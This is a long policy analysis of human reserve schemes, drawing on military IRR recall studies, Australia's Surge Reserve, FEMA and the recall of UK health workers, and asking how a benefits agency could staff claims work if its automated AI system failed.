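The Army Research Institute studied how much the recalled soldiers had forgotten. Robert Wisher and others built a database of 17,306 people who had reported, with performance scores for 6,390 of them. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) summarises their finding that job knowledge fell mostly within the first six months after soldiers left, while skill with weapons fell mostly after ten months. Soldiers who had done well on the Army's skill tests while serving forgot less, and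 people's own assessments of their skill predicted their performance well.

Evans also followed one company of 241 light infantrymen through their refresher training and found little apparent decay in basic skills. This can be reconciled with the evidence that skills decay. Recalled infantrymen had been away for six months on average, and Evans tested only their fitness and shooting. Wisher's group had found that shooting held up for longer than six months and that infantry skills decayed less than those of tank crews or combat engineers. The company's scores also came from its refresher training, so they do not show how well the men would have performed on arrival.

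The written tests are the better guide for claims work, because a caseworker's job depends mostly on knowledge. The test results support the refresher every three to six months that the laboratory evidence suggested. They don't show what happens after several years, because nearly all the people in the study had left within the previous 12 months. For the same reason, the finding that weapons skills decline after ten months is based on only the last few months of that range.

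### Five days of retraining

A mobilisation exercise in 1993 included people who had been away much longer. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) reports on the retraining of 99 volunteers, some of whom had left active duty more than ten years earlier, and analyses results for 76. Half had served at least one full tour. The others had been on active duty only for their initial training, before joining part-time units.

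The soldiers trained for five days, waking at 4:30 in the morning and finishing at 10 at night. They spent three of those days on engineering tasks such as tying knots, priming explosives and laying mines. They took a written test before and after the training, with a pass mark of 70%. The share who passed rose from 38% to 63%. On the second test, 75% of those who had served a full tour passed, compared with 53% of those who had only initial training.

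Aptitude mattered even more. Among soldiers who had scored in the top half on the armed forces' test for recruits, 93% passed after training. The pass rate for the lower half was 47% according to the study's summary, but 43% when calculated from its detailed results.

| Service and aptitude | Soldiers | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 18 | 78% | 100% |
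| Full tour, lower aptitude | 18 | 44% | 50% |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 12 | 25% | 83% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 22 | 9% | 36% |

The five-day course therefore greatly helped quick learners who had lost their knowledge or never had much of it, but did very little for experienced soldiers with lower scores. The average score on questions about tasks the course left out also stayed at about 48%. A week's refresher on one type of claim is unlikely to restore a caseworker's knowledge of other types.

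Wisher and colleagues found that time since active duty had no systematic effect, whether soldiers had been away for under two years, two to four years or longer. They concluded that the Army should stop using the date soldiers left as its only basis for choosing whom to recall. That advice seems sound, but the evidence that time does not matter is weak. The study divided 76 people by service, aptitude and time away, which left about six in each group, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Time since active duty was also a poor measure of time without practice for soldiers with only initial training, because they had gone on to part-time units and the researchers could not establish how much engineering they did there.

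Other results in the study suggest that time away did matter. In a separate analysis, months since release was one of three strong influences on test scores. In the practical tests, higher-aptitude soldiers with only initial training completed 98% of tasks without error or prompting if they had left within the past two years, and 87% if they had been away for more than four. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction expected if soldiers forget skills over time.

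The exercise also mainly measured how quickly people relearn, whereas the laboratory studies behind the 2025 meta-analysis measured how much they retain. Before teaching each task, the instructors offered the practical test to anyone who felt ready. Very few took it, and they generally failed. After a demonstration and a short practice session, the same group completed more than 80% of the tests without error. The soldiers had forgotten a good deal but could recover much of it within hours.

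Some of that recovery may not have lasted. The practical tests came straight after the teaching, and Wisher and colleagues caution that a soldier who has just watched an instructor may only be copying from short-term memory. The soldiers who needed the most coaching did worst on the final written test. Instructors may also have graded basic soldiering skills, such as first aid and map reading, too generously. They passed every soldier on all 12 tasks, but average written scores on the same subjects rose only from 56% to 58%. An agency that retrains caseworkers should have someone other than the trainer score them, and should test them again a week or two later.

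The findings are most useful to an agency for deciding whom to call first. A caseworker who left three years ago with ten years' service and a good accuracy record may be a better choice than someone who left last month after only basic training. But Wisher and colleagues explicitly limit their findings to step-by-step procedures. Claims work includes many of these, such as calculating a payment, but the exercise did not test tasks like weighing conflicting medical evidence.

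### Trained people do not make a trained unit

Most recalled IRR soldiers joined units that were already working. The Army National Guard's combat brigades, which are large part-time formations, had to become ready as whole organisations, and this took much longer. *Assessing the Structure and Mix of Future Active and Reserve Forces* (Brauner, Thie and Brown, 1992) reports that the Army mobilised three of these brigades after a decision in November 1990. Prewar readiness ratings implied that they would need 30 to 40 more days of training. The Army judged the 48th Brigade ready 91 days after its call-up, as the war was ending.

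The delay had causes besides lack of skill. The Army had previously required combat units to be able to do a major part of their wartime mission, but it had since set a much higher standard. It had enough full-time combat units, so it had little reason to hurry. The result is also hard to generalise because, GAO argued, the Army had no objective test of readiness and had used an unusually large number of full-time trainers.

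Other part-time units were ready much sooner. Flying units mobilised within 24 hours and were prepared to deploy in less than 72, with little or no further training. The Air Force held them to the same standards as full-time units and paid for more training in peacetime. Their speed also partly reflects a simpler process, because the Air Force generally accepted their stated readiness without a formal check after mobilisation. They still performed well in the war. Many Army support units also deployed quickly, but they had to meet a lower standard than the combat brigades.

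An office that has automated all of its claims work is more like the brigade, because its returning staff have no working team to join. If rebuilding a team took 91 days (about 65 working days) and the agency wanted to clear the urgent backlog in the 60 working days after that, it would need 2,083 reservists instead of 1,000 under the earlier backlog formula. An office where people still decide some claims could add reservists to a working team, as the Army did with the IRR.

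Before the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) became available, the Army filled early-deploying units with people from other reserve units, which were then short-staffed when their own turn came. Some units also lost critical skills when members volunteered. These units were often short of qualified people to begin with. GAO's *Skill Qualifications of National Guard and Reserve Members* found that about a quarter of reservists were not fully trained for their posts, partly because equipment and missions had changed.

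Assigning people to a particular office in advance was meant to avoid such problems, and in some units it did. Brinkerhoff and colleagues found that augmentees and their units were both pleased with the arrangement when they had trained and worked together. But the Army used only 17% of its augmentees, and about three-quarters of those it compelled to serve reported in March 1991 or later, after the fighting had stopped. Brinkerhoff and colleagues suspect that commanders who had never worked with their augmentees were reluctant to rely on them in a crisis. Claims managers might be just as reluctant to rely on reservists they had never met.

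### Where the training money went

The Army's experience before the war shows how easily a reserve can lose its training budget. For the 1988 fiscal year, the Army set aside almost $72 million to train the IRR for mobilisation. It then moved about $18 million of this elsewhere, mostly to train drilling reservists and officer cadets. It spent more than $14 million of the remaining $54 million on work it did not class as training, such as helping to recruit for the military academy at West Point. Together these diversions took about 45% of the original budget.

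Only 4% of IRR members received any training that year, and many of them were not the people the Army would have needed first. The Army expected to use about 115,000 IRR soldiers in the first 30 days of a war but trained only about 8,000 of them. Almost 70% of the early vacancies in units were for the lowest enlisted skill levels, yet officers received 62% of the training money, largely because they needed courses for promotion. The Army could have ordered members with priority skills to train for up to 15 days a year, but did not. It turned away some volunteers for lack of funds.

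The Army also did not know what training its reservists needed. *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options* (Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues, 1986) had called for better information on skill retention, the cost of refresher courses and people's willingness to attend them. In 1987 the Army commissioned a $251,000 study. The plan was to train at least 120 soldiers in each of three occupations and retest 40 of them after two months, another 40 after six and the rest after a year. After a year, ten people came back for retesting in one occupation, three in another and none in the third.

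The preliminary results suggested that skills improved with time away. The soldiers who came back were probably keener or more capable than those who did not, though GAO reports no test of this. An agency that made skill tests optional for its reservists would have the same problem, because its records would look best when only the most able people attended. It should therefore make the tests a condition of staying on the list.

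### Recalling caseworkers on military terms

A government could gain the legal right to recall caseworkers for several years after they leave by making this a condition of their redundancy payments, much as American recruits accept eight years of total service when they enlist. The contract would not be enough if people forgot its terms. About 30% of the recalled infantrymen who answered a question about their obligation said they had not realised when they enlisted that it would outlast their active service. At a short yearly meeting, the government could remind former caseworkers of the duty, update their addresses and identify those who had moved abroad or taken jobs they could not leave.

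A formal order also protects the person who receives it. One reserve general, Ross Pickus, thought that many augmentees needed orders to safeguard their civilian jobs, and some who served reported that their employers had demoted or dismissed them. Former caseworkers would need a legal right to return to their current jobs, even in a voluntary scheme. People with well-paid careers may still leave the reserve. Brinkerhoff and colleagues record 2,000 resignations and retirements among Army doctors shortly after the war, which they attribute mainly to money. Caseworkers who have moved into law or insurance could leave for similar reasons.

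Short retraining is harder to copy, because the Army kept the schools, manuals and instructors it needed. In the 1993 exercise, most of the instructors came from a reserve unit whose wartime job was training, and there was about one instructor for every six soldiers. At that ratio, 600 returning caseworkers would need 100 instructors who knew the current rules. The engineers also returned to knots and mines that had changed little, whereas benefit rules change more.

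Planning for the wrong emergency can waste the first weeks of a call-up. The Army had set up its computers to send mainly technical specialists to 22 bases for a war in Europe, but in 1991 it wanted mostly combat soldiers and had to reorganise the call-up around nine bases. At those bases it lost records, repeated tests and issued incomplete uniforms, and 56% of the infantrymen surveyed by Terry and colleagues reported problems with processing. A claims office should rehearse more than one kind of call-up, including one in which its usual computer systems are unavailable.

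The biggest difference is that thousands of soldiers leave active duty every year, so in 1991 the Army could draw mainly on people who had left within the past year. A benefits agency that automates completely gets only one such group, and a year later nobody in its reserve has left recently. From then on, the agency has no reservists like those who produced the 83% show rate and the infantrymen's good scores.

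## Audits and surveys of civilian reserve corps and surge pools

Civilian governments can rarely order former staff back to work, as the US Army did in 1991, so they mostly borrow people already on the payroll. Australia has done this on a large scale for benefit claims, and its experience is the closest match to a claims office losing its AI. The main difference from recalling former caseworkers is that most of the people Australia sent had never done the work.

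### Australia's borrowed claims staff

In March 2020 the pandemic put many Australians out of work, and applications for JobSeeker, the main unemployment payment, overwhelmed Services Australia. On 26 March the prime minister directed agencies to name employees they could spare. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Mobile*, an estimated 87% of staff were busy with critical services, which left the rest free to move. Within weeks agencies had named 5,350 people for temporary transfer, and 2,165 eventually went to Services Australia.

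*Thousands of public servants volunteer for APS surge reserve* (The Canberra Times, 2021) reports that the agency processed 1.3 million JobSeeker claims in 55 days, including more than 53,000 on its busiest day, and that this volume normally took two and a half years. That is about 17 times the usual rate. The borrowed staff can't have processed most of the claims, because they would have needed to complete 600 each, or 11 a day for all 55 days, and some of them answered phones instead or arrived late. The government had also waived the assets test and several waiting periods, which made claims easier to decide. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra people contributed.

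In a staff survey, 80% of those sent to the agency's call and processing centres said they had no previous experience of such work. The deployed staff phoned claimants, entered new customers into unfamiliar systems, answered enquiries and processed applications. When the commission asked what should improve, they wanted better training and induction, and clearer information about processes and working arrangements.

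The national auditor judged the deployment effective, but found that officials had done much of the planning while it was under way. Government News reports that no framework existed for moving staff on this scale, some staff learned of their deployment only the day before they started, and agencies gave conflicting information about overtime and allowances. The taskforce in charge never worked out what the deployments cost.

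The pandemic both created the demand for this work and freed people to do it. Questacon, the national science museum, closed and sent 35 casual staff to Services Australia. If a benefits agency lost its AI in an ordinary year, the museum would stay open and need its staff. Other agencies that used the same AI would be short of people too.

Even in 2020, agencies found it much easier to move people internally than to send them to other agencies. By mid-May they had redeployed more than 8,900 employees within their own organisations and just over 2,000 to other agencies. People who stay with the same employer usually keep their system accounts and security clearances, and their managers can arrange a transfer without negotiating with another agency. A benefits agency should therefore start its list with its own staff in other jobs, especially those who used to decide claims, although there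 will be fewer of these staff as the agency cuts posts.

### How many would come again

These figures do not give a show rate. The auditor counted more than 4,000 people as available by the end of September, fewer than the commission's 5,350, and about 2,240 moved to other agencies. But large-scale deployment had wound down from May because Services Australia had enough help, so many of the others were probably never asked. Some people on the lists also turned out to be unavailable for health reasons.

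The survey gives a rough measure of willingness. About 64% of respondents said they would volunteer again for critical work in another agency, and 65% named at least one good thing about the experience, most often the chance to help the public. The 64% figure probably overstates how many would come when called, because a survey answer commits no one to serve and the most enthusiastic people may have been more likely to reply. Not everyone who went in 2020 had a free choice, because the commission had told staff who refused redeployment to take leave or face discipline.

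If 64% reported, which is a generous assumption, and beginners worked at a quarter of a current caseworker's speed, the agency would need 300 / (0.64 × 0.25) = 1,875 people on its roster to cover the 300 urgent posts in the earlier example. It would need 938 former caseworkers if they reported at the same rate and worked at half speed. Surge staff would therefore have to be much easier to recruit than former caseworkers to make up for their inexperience.

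Managers' willingness to release staff also limits surge pools. When the commission asked agencies what had made it hard to identify people to send, 23% cited their own essential work, 17% a lack of central data on staff skills, and only 9% employees' availability or willingness. In a 2019 survey, staff who saw barriers to temporary moves had also cited the difficulty of justifying their release. The commission says the government's clear priorities made this easier during the crisis. Managers might be less willing to release staff when another agency's software fails.

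### The permanent Surge Reserve

In April 2021 the heads of Australia's departments made the arrangement permanent as the APS Surge Reserve. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Surging to meet demand* reports that more than 2,000 employees volunteered in the first month, and that by October the service had met more than 70 requests for surge staff and deployed over 3,000 people. The commission's *Mobility* describes three larger call-ups in 2022.

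| Start of call-up | Work | Surge staff | Output of the whole operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Payments to people who lost income in lockdowns | More than 700 nominated | Over 4.1 million claims processed |
| January 2022 | Pandemic leave payments | About 500, from 19 agencies | Over 730,000 claims to process |
| March 2022 | Flood recovery payments | Over 500, from 18 agencies | More than 1.3 million claims paid |
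| May 2022 | Telephone voting in the federal election | Over 1,000, from six agencies | Over 70,000 voters served |

As in 2020, the claims totals include work by the host agency's regular staff. If the 500 people lent in January 2022 had handled every leave claim, they would have processed about 1,460 each. The emergency payments also had fairly simple conditions, so they suited newcomers better than contested disability claims would.

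In 2022 the commission reported that reaching the requested number of volunteer nominations took an average of 13 to 17 days. The earlier backlog calculation allowed 20 working days for all of mobilisation. If the commission's figures are also working days, that leaves three to seven days for releasing people, arranging their access and teaching them the job. Mobilisation can be faster for small requests. When New South Wales asked for up to 64 contact tracers in July 2021, more than 90 people came forward and several started within 48 hours.

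The commission has since tried to shorten the wait by registering people in advance. *Public servants invited to register for surge reserve through new portal* (Johnson, 2023) describes a website where staff keep their own profiles up to date. This should make volunteers easier to find, but their managers still have to agree to release them.

Reservists get little training. They take a centrally run online "baseline" course before they deploy, and the commission offers members some learning to prepare for future call-ups. The commission describes no regular practice on claims and no test of whether members could decide one. That is reasonable for a reserve whose next task might be flood payments or an election. A reserve for one benefit could train for that benefit, but it would be less useful for other work.

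The commission planned initial terms of up to eight weeks, which is long enough to respond to a flood but too short to rebuild a claims service. A six-month call-up would need at least three full groups and part of a fourth, so keeping 300 people at work throughout would take about 975 people. If each person spent the first week learning, the agency would lose an eighth of their time, compared with about 4% for someone who stayed for six months.

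The Surge Reserve's main attraction is its low standing cost, which looks low partly because home agencies keep paying the people they lend. If all 500 people lent to Services Australia in January 2022 had stayed for eight weeks, their home agencies would have paid for about 77 years of work done there. This may well be worth it in an emergency, but the expense should be counted.

### Numbers without error rates

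The Australian Public Service Commission's targets for the reserve provide little evidence of whether its members can do the work. The Commission aimed to increase the number of people who had volunteered and agreed to be contacted, and to have host agencies report that the reserve helped them. It surveys the agencies online at the end of each call-up, according to its *Notes on assessment, methodologies and data sources*.

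A count of volunteers gives the upper limit on how many could come, and a host agency knows whether its queue got shorter. But the count can rise while members forget what they have learned, and a manager desperate for help may be grateful for people who make many mistakes. In January 2022, each percentage point of wrong decisions would have meant about 7,300 wrongly decided claims, which neither target would have revealed.

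An agency could measure accuracy fairly cheaply by taking 400 decisions by surge staff and 400 similar ones by regular staff, removing the names, and having experienced caseworkers check them all. If about 10% were wrong, each group's error rate would be accurate to within roughly three percentage points, which is enough to detect a serious difference between the groups. The check would also provide an actual figure for the quality of novices' work.

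There is little recent evidence on the reserve. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Public service reform in a complex world* (2026), an evaluation of 59 reforms begun since October 2022, contains no results for the Surge Reserve, which is older than the reform programme. The commission's recruitment page gives no membership figure, so the 2021 figure of 2,000 volunteers is a poor guide to how many people the reserve could call on today.

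According to the evaluation, about 42% of public servants in 2025 said their immediate team had gaps in skills or capability, down from 46% in 2023. Managers of those teams have a reason to keep their best people rather than release them to the reserve. The evaluation also found that contractors, consultants and other external labour made up 27% of the total workforce in 2021–22. Only public servants can join the reserve, so these workers were not eligible. The government has since converted more than 13,000 external roles into public service jobs, which should widen the pool.

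### When novices would be worth having

Australia's experience still suggests that beginners can help with claims work within weeks. After a handback, the office would need simple tasks to give them, experienced supervisors, and systems they can work on.

Much of the work on a claim is simple enough to give to newcomers. They can phone a claimant for a missing document, request medical records, enter details and send standard letters, while a caseworker makes the decision. But an office where AI has done all of this for two years may have no written procedure for doing it by hand. Someone has to break the work into steps before the call-up, because there will be no time once claims are piling up.

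Supervisors are harder to find. Services Australia's borrowed staff joined an organisation full of people who knew the job. Suppose an automated office has 50 current caseworkers and each supervises six novices, the ratio of soldiers to instructors in the Army's 1993 exercise, so the office can use 300 novices. If the novices work at a quarter of normal speed, they do the work of 75 posts. The 50 caseworkers could have done the work of 50 posts if they weren't supervising, so bringing in 300 people adds only 25 posts' worth of work.

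The gain depends heavily on how simple the tasks are. If the novices reached half of normal speed on a narrow set of tasks, they would do the work of 150 posts, a net gain of 100. If they worked at less than a sixth of normal speed, the office would process more claims without them, because the caseworkers supervising them could work on claims instead. These figures assume that supervisors do nothing else, which is probably too pessimistic after the first few weeks. If the office had no current caseworkers, extra novices would mainly produce files that nobody was competent to approve.

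In 2020 Services Australia's existing computer systems were overloaded but still in place, and that may not be true after a handback. An agency can check in advance by having a few newcomers process live claims for a day with the AI switched off. This would test the forms and accounts as well as the people.

### The American corps that never filled up

The US State Department tried to build a more ambitious reserve, later known as the Civilian Response Corps, to send civilians to countries recovering from war. Its active component had full-time staff whose job was to deploy at short notice. The standby component was a surge pool of federal employees with other jobs. For the reserve component, the department wanted outsiders such as police officers, engineers, judges and public administrators, who would become federal workers when called.

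GAO examined these plans in November 2007 and found problems with every part. The department was struggling to fill its active posts and had little training available for standby volunteers. Other agencies could not get money for overseas work unrelated to their domestic duties, and lending staff could leave their own units short. Congress had set aside $50 million for the reserve of outsiders, but the department could not spend it until Congress passed another law.

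Congress passed that law in 2008, when plans called for 250 active, 2,000 standby and 2,000 reserve members. It never funded the reserve component. In 2011 the department absorbed the office that ran the corps into a new bureau, which phased out the corps over the following years.

The corps had to find people willing to work in dangerous places, which a benefits agency does not. Its difficulty in getting agencies to lend staff is more relevant. The lending agency loses workers while another agency benefits. Paying the lending agency for each person would partly solve this, and would also make the cost of the reserve visible. The component for outsiders shows that a government can also approve a reserve in principle and go years without funding it.

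### Disaster workers who turned down the call

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) depends far more heavily on reservists, on-call employees whom it pays only while they are working on a disaster. It can also draw on the Surge Capacity Force, which consists of federal employees from other offices. The Department of Homeland Security first deployed its own staff through the force after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and opened it to the rest of the federal government during the 2017 hurricanes.

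FEMA has run short of disaster staff. GAO reported in 2020 that many who were available during the 2017 and 2018 seasons declined to deploy, often because of burnout or harsh field conditions. In 2023 it found that FEMA had about 11,400 disaster employees at the start of the 2022 fiscal year against a target of 17,670, a gap of roughly 35%. GAO warned in September 2025 that departures that year had reduced the workforce further.

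Claims work is less gruelling than living in a disaster zone, so refusals should be rarer, but frequent or very long call-ups could still cause burnout. Since 2022 a federal law has protected FEMA reservists' civilian jobs while they are away, which removes one reason for refusing but doesn't reduce exhaustion.

The 2020 report also contains some of the only evidence in this field on the quality of the work. FEMA formally records who is qualified for which job, but field staff in GAO's focus groups repeatedly described colleagues who were listed as qualified and lacked the necessary skills. These are opinions, and people may remember an incompetent colleague better than a competent one. Still, the accounts are another reason to test reservists on real files.

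An April 2025 audit found that the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of local American volunteer units that help in health emergencies, had unreliable data on its volunteers. As with the Army's missing addresses, an out-of-date volunteer list yields fewer people than expected, and the agency may wrongly conclude that its volunteers are unwilling.

Canada's federal police force, the RCMP, has come to rely more on its reserve. meadowlakeNOW's *RCMP’s much-needed reserve program grappling with numerous challenges* (2026) reports that an internal evaluation found the reserve helps to fill staffing gaps but has weak recruitment, training and management, and that its lack of a clear mandate leads to inconsistency. Filling everyday vacancies gives reservists practice, but it may leave few of them available in an emergency.

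### Two recent proposals

In November 2025 the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, published a plan for AI surge capacity, a way to bring people with AI expertise into the US government quickly in a crisis. These experts would complement a reserve of caseworkers, because they might find out why a system had failed or whether it was safe to restart, but would not know how to decide a disability claim.

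Specialists would help a claims office mainly by shortening the call-up. If they got the system running again in 60 working days instead of 120, the backlog of claims that could wait would be half as large and the reservists could go home sooner. The specialists would help much less after a loss of trust.

Any such scheme would face the difficulties that held back the Civilian Response Corps. People with the right skills already have demanding jobs, and their employers would be busiest in the same crisis. An employer that had built the failed system would be especially busy, and would have a conflict of interest in investigating it. The government would need to arrange each expert's pay, security clearance and release from work beforehand, and to include some experts who do not work for its main suppliers.

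A 2026 bill would create a Diplomatic Reserve Corps. Diplomacy resembles claims work more than disaster relief does, because it depends on judgement and on knowledge that goes out of date. A former diplomat who returns after five years may write as well as ever but no longer know the people or policies involved.

If the bill becomes law, the experience of the Civilian Response Corps suggests checking whether Congress funds training in years without a call-up and whether members have an agreed way to leave their other jobs. FEMA's experience suggests also checking whether members' skills are tested. All three measures cost money before the first call-up, when the cheapest option is to produce only a list of names.

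## The record of rehired retirees and former employees

The cheapest reserve is a list of people who used to do the job. They have already learned the work, and if they do no training between call-ups, the agency pays for little except keeping the list up to date. Two clerks could maintain a list of 1,000 former caseworkers for two salaries a year, compared with 45 salaries if each reservist trained for ten days a year. But after full automation the list can only shrink, because the office no longer employs people to decide claims.

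### What American pensioners can earn

The US government allows agencies to rehire its pensioners, whom it calls reemployed annuitants, but the usual terms are unattractive. *Dual Compensation Waivers for Reemployed Annuitants*, a General Services Administration order, sets out the general rule that a returning retiree's pay falls by the amount of the pension. Someone with a $30,000 pension who returns to an $80,000 job therefore receives only $50,000 for a year's work, on top of the pension.

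With a waiver, the retiree keeps both in full. FEDweek lists the limits for one common kind of waiver, which agencies can use for emergencies and for training or mentoring staff, among other purposes. Under it, a retiree can work up to 520 hours in the first six months after retiring, 1,040 hours in any 12 months, and 3,120 hours in total. A full-time call-up of 120 working days takes 960 hours, which fits within the yearly limit for anyone who did not retire very recently, but a full-year call-up would exceed that limit.

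The limit on numbers is a bigger obstacle. Retirees on these terms can't exceed 2.5% of an agency's full-time workforce, and the agency has to justify going above 1%. To bring back 600 caseworkers at once, an agency would need 24,000 full-time staff. One that automates and shrinks to 5,000 could bring back only 125, even though automation increases its need for a reserve.

Other waivers cover emergencies and hard-to-fill posts, but the head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, grants these case by case, according to PolicyRisk. OPM's *Dual Compensation Waivers* adds that OPM can refuse a request that meets all the criteria. The hour-limited authority also has an expiry date, and an OPM memo shows that Congress once extended it retroactively. An agency that plans to rely on pensioners should therefore obtain its waivers, or the power to grant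 them, before it needs the workers.

Few of the pensioners whom federal agencies rehire are former civil servants returning to their old work. GAO's *Human Capital* (2014) counted about 171,000 rehired pensioners in the 2013 fiscal year, or 8% of the federal workforce, up from 95,000 in 2004. The Department of Defense employed about 80% of them, and 98% of those were retired members of the armed forces. At most about 37,000 of the total were therefore retired civil servants.

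Agencies rarely used the hour-limited waiver in its first years. Nextgov's *GAO* (2012) reports that the Treasury, the heaviest user among six agencies that GAO examined, used it 167 times in 2010 and 214 times in 2011. The Postal Service used it once in 2010. OPM later suspended its requirement that agencies report their use of the waiver, which makes it harder to find out whether use is still rare. The Social Security Administration is the most relevant employer for claims work. SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration’s Rehired Annuitants* (2015) reports that the agency was rehiring pensioners as it faced the loss of its most experienced staff.

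### Britain's recall of doctors and nurses

In March 2020 the United Kingdom tried to bring back tens of thousands of former health workers for the pandemic. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, gave temporary registration to 34,837 doctors, nearly all within nine days, and let them opt out. Massey (2024), in *Witness Statement of Mr Charles Hamilton Massey*, explains that the GMC had no power to make anyone return and no role in finding them work. Nurses had to opt in, and NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020) found that about a fifth of those eligible (14,251 of 73,000) joined the temporary register.

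The health service in England then checked the returners and offered them to trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. The figures for doctors come from RCSEd's *Bringing Returning Doctors into the Workforce, GMC Survey Results* (2020). Those for all professions come from Pritchard (2024), the NHS England chief executive's statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic.

| Stage | Doctors, by June 2020 | Nurses and midwives, by July 2020 | All professions, whole programme |
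|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible or registered | 34,837 (UK) | 73,000 (UK) | At least 84,700 |
| Came forward | About 16,000 | 11,834 (England) | 33,533 |
| Passed checks | About 6,000 | 3,490 | 14,311 |
| Put to work | Under 10% offered a job | 1,007 employed | 4,098 employed |

Only 12% of the people whose applications the programme processed got a front-line job through it, and nearly a third of those jobs were in the later vaccination campaign. Returners delivered about 250,000 hours of care, an average of 61 hours each. In total, that is about 142 years of full-time work. These figures leave out people who found work in other ways. Some nurses gave up on the official process and rang their local hospital.

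These percentages are not show rates, because most people who came forward were never asked to work. *NMC update on number of people on temporary register* (Binyon, 2020), an internal email from April, gives a better idea of willingness. About 15–20% of nurses who had opted in dropped out before the health service could place them. Some were isolating or did not want front-line work, while others failed the checks or stopped replying. If all the rest had come when asked, the show rate would have been 80–85%, close to that of the soldiers recalled in 1991. The true figure was probably lower, since some people who stay on a list will still refuse a particular job.

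### Why so few reached the wards

The official explanation is that hospitals needed fewer returners than expected. NHS England's *Focus on recruitment* says the service managed peak demand without them. Hospitals had stopped most planned operations, which freed their own staff. In a survey of 11 directors of nursing, redeployed staff accounted for more than three-quarters of the extra nurses in Covid areas. RCSEd reported that the trusts' personnel directors did not need extra doctors at that point and had no money to employ them.

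Local managers consulted for the nursing review disputed this account, saying they would have employed more returners if they had known more about them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* concluded that the country's healthcare systems had come close to collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of work for thousands of qualified people.

Delay probably explains much of the disagreement. After a nurse filled in the survey about skills and availability, the details took an average of 26.5 days to reach an employer. Hospitals that urgently needed staff in early April had made other arrangements by May. The survey also collected too little information about people's experience and the shifts they could work, so local teams had to screen them again.

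Many returners did not fit the jobs available. About 45% of the returning doctors were over 60, and age made Covid more dangerous. Others could work only a few hours or had to look after their families, which made hospital shifts difficult. Claims work suits such people better because they can do it from home and without working nights.

A benefits agency would also have more use for people who arrive late, because unpaid claims stay in the queue until somebody decides them, whereas an epidemic peak passes. An agency that had automated everything could not redeploy existing staff as the hospitals did, because it would have few left. The low number of returning staff employed in Britain therefore understates how many former caseworkers an agency could use, but it is a better guide to how long it might take to check and place them.

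There is little evidence on how well the returners worked. Between March 2020 and June 2022 the GMC received concerns about 250 doctors with temporary registration, under 1% of the total. Massey also says the GMC did not know how many had been deployed, so these figures don't give an error rate. Some nurses who returned through NHS Professionals, an agency that supplies temporary hospital staff, had a day or half a day of training, and others had none. Ward colleagues often didn't know these nurses were returners and expected them to take a normal caseload. Some of the nurses felt overwhelmed and left.

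### Going back to people who know you

NHS Professionals booked more shifts per person for recruits who already had a match with a hospital, typically because they had worked there before. It placed 4,866 of these recruits and booked them 134,458 shifts, about 28 each. Another 3,001 people who passed its checks had no such connection, and it booked them 18,196 shifts, about six each. The comparison is rough, because over half of the first group were healthcare assistants, whom hospitals may have found easier to use. Still, it suggests that an agency should recall people to their old teams and have their former managers call them.

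People are also more willing to return when the terms suit them. Health Education England reported that 44% of the 10,300 nursing staff who retired between July 2021 and June 2022 had rejoined the health service within a year. The government had changed the pension rules so that staff could return without losing pension, and hospitals had to offer flexible hours. Many had probably arranged to come back before they left, so an unplanned recall would likely bring back a smaller share. Still, the figure shows that many retirees can be brought back if they don't lose money by returning.

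Far fewer returners wanted to stay permanently. Merrifield's *One in six GP Covid returners 'would consider staying on'* reports a GMC survey of 3,745 family doctors with temporary registration. By late 2020, a quarter had worked or received an offer of work. Only 3% of the whole group said they were highly likely to restore their normal registration, and another 14% said they might. If an agency has lost trust in its AI and needs staff for years, returners can cover the first months while it recruits, but most will not stay permanently. In RCNi's *Asking retirees back to support NHS 'won't solve staffing issue'*, nursing workforce specialist James Buchan likewise argues that reserves are for short, urgent demands.

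The health service turned its recall into a standing reserve. It began a pilot at ten sites in March 2021 and established the Health and Care Reserve that September, with 4,000 recruits. In one part of the reserve, qualified professionals work occasional shifts. The other part trains people for narrow supporting tasks, which frees professionals for harder work. An agency could similarly bring back former caseworkers for occasional shifts and train newcomers for supporting tasks.

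### Retired programmers for old computers

In April 2020 New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, the 1950s programming language used in the state's unemployment benefits system. Government Technology reports that weekly claims had risen from about 9,000 to 206,000 in two weeks. Connecticut and three other states were also recruiting COBOL programmers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey Pleas for COBOL Coders for 40-Year-Old Mainframes Amid Coronavirus Crunch*. New Jersey was asking for volunteers even though such programmers could earn $55 to $85 an hour.

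Michigan Public (2020) describes a private reserve that already existed, COBOL Cowboys, whose 78-year-old founder, Bill Hinshaw, kept a roster of 350 experienced programmers for emergencies. By then, more COBOL programmers were retired than working in computing departments. Retired specialists can evidently stay useful for decades, but these programmers' knowledge stayed current because the computers had hardly changed. Caseworkers lack that advantage because benefit rules change every year.

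Several states also wanted the same people from the roster in the same month, which is a weakness of any shared pool. How much the programmers helped is unclear. The governor's widely covered appeal shows only that the state was short of people. To judge the pool, one would need to know how many programmers answered, how many the states accepted, and how much faster claims moved as a result.

### Asking dismissed staff to come back

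Unlike retired nurses, former employees of an automated office may have been pushed out by their employer. In 2025, for example, the US government dismissed or bought out large numbers of staff and then asked some to return. NewsNation's *Trump administration rehiring hundreds of workers laid off by DOGE* reports that more than 201,000 people had left federal jobs by September, including thousands from the GSA.

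That month the GSA offered hundreds of its former employees their jobs back. They had until the end of the week to decide and would start on 6 October, after what the Associated Press called in effect a seven-month paid holiday (*Trump administration rehires hundreds of federal employees laid off by DOGE*, carried by East Idaho News). Seven months' pay is 58% of a yearly salary, enough to give one reservist ten paid training days a year for nearly 13 years. The GSA therefore paid much more than a planned reserve would have cost, and its staff got no practice in the meantime.

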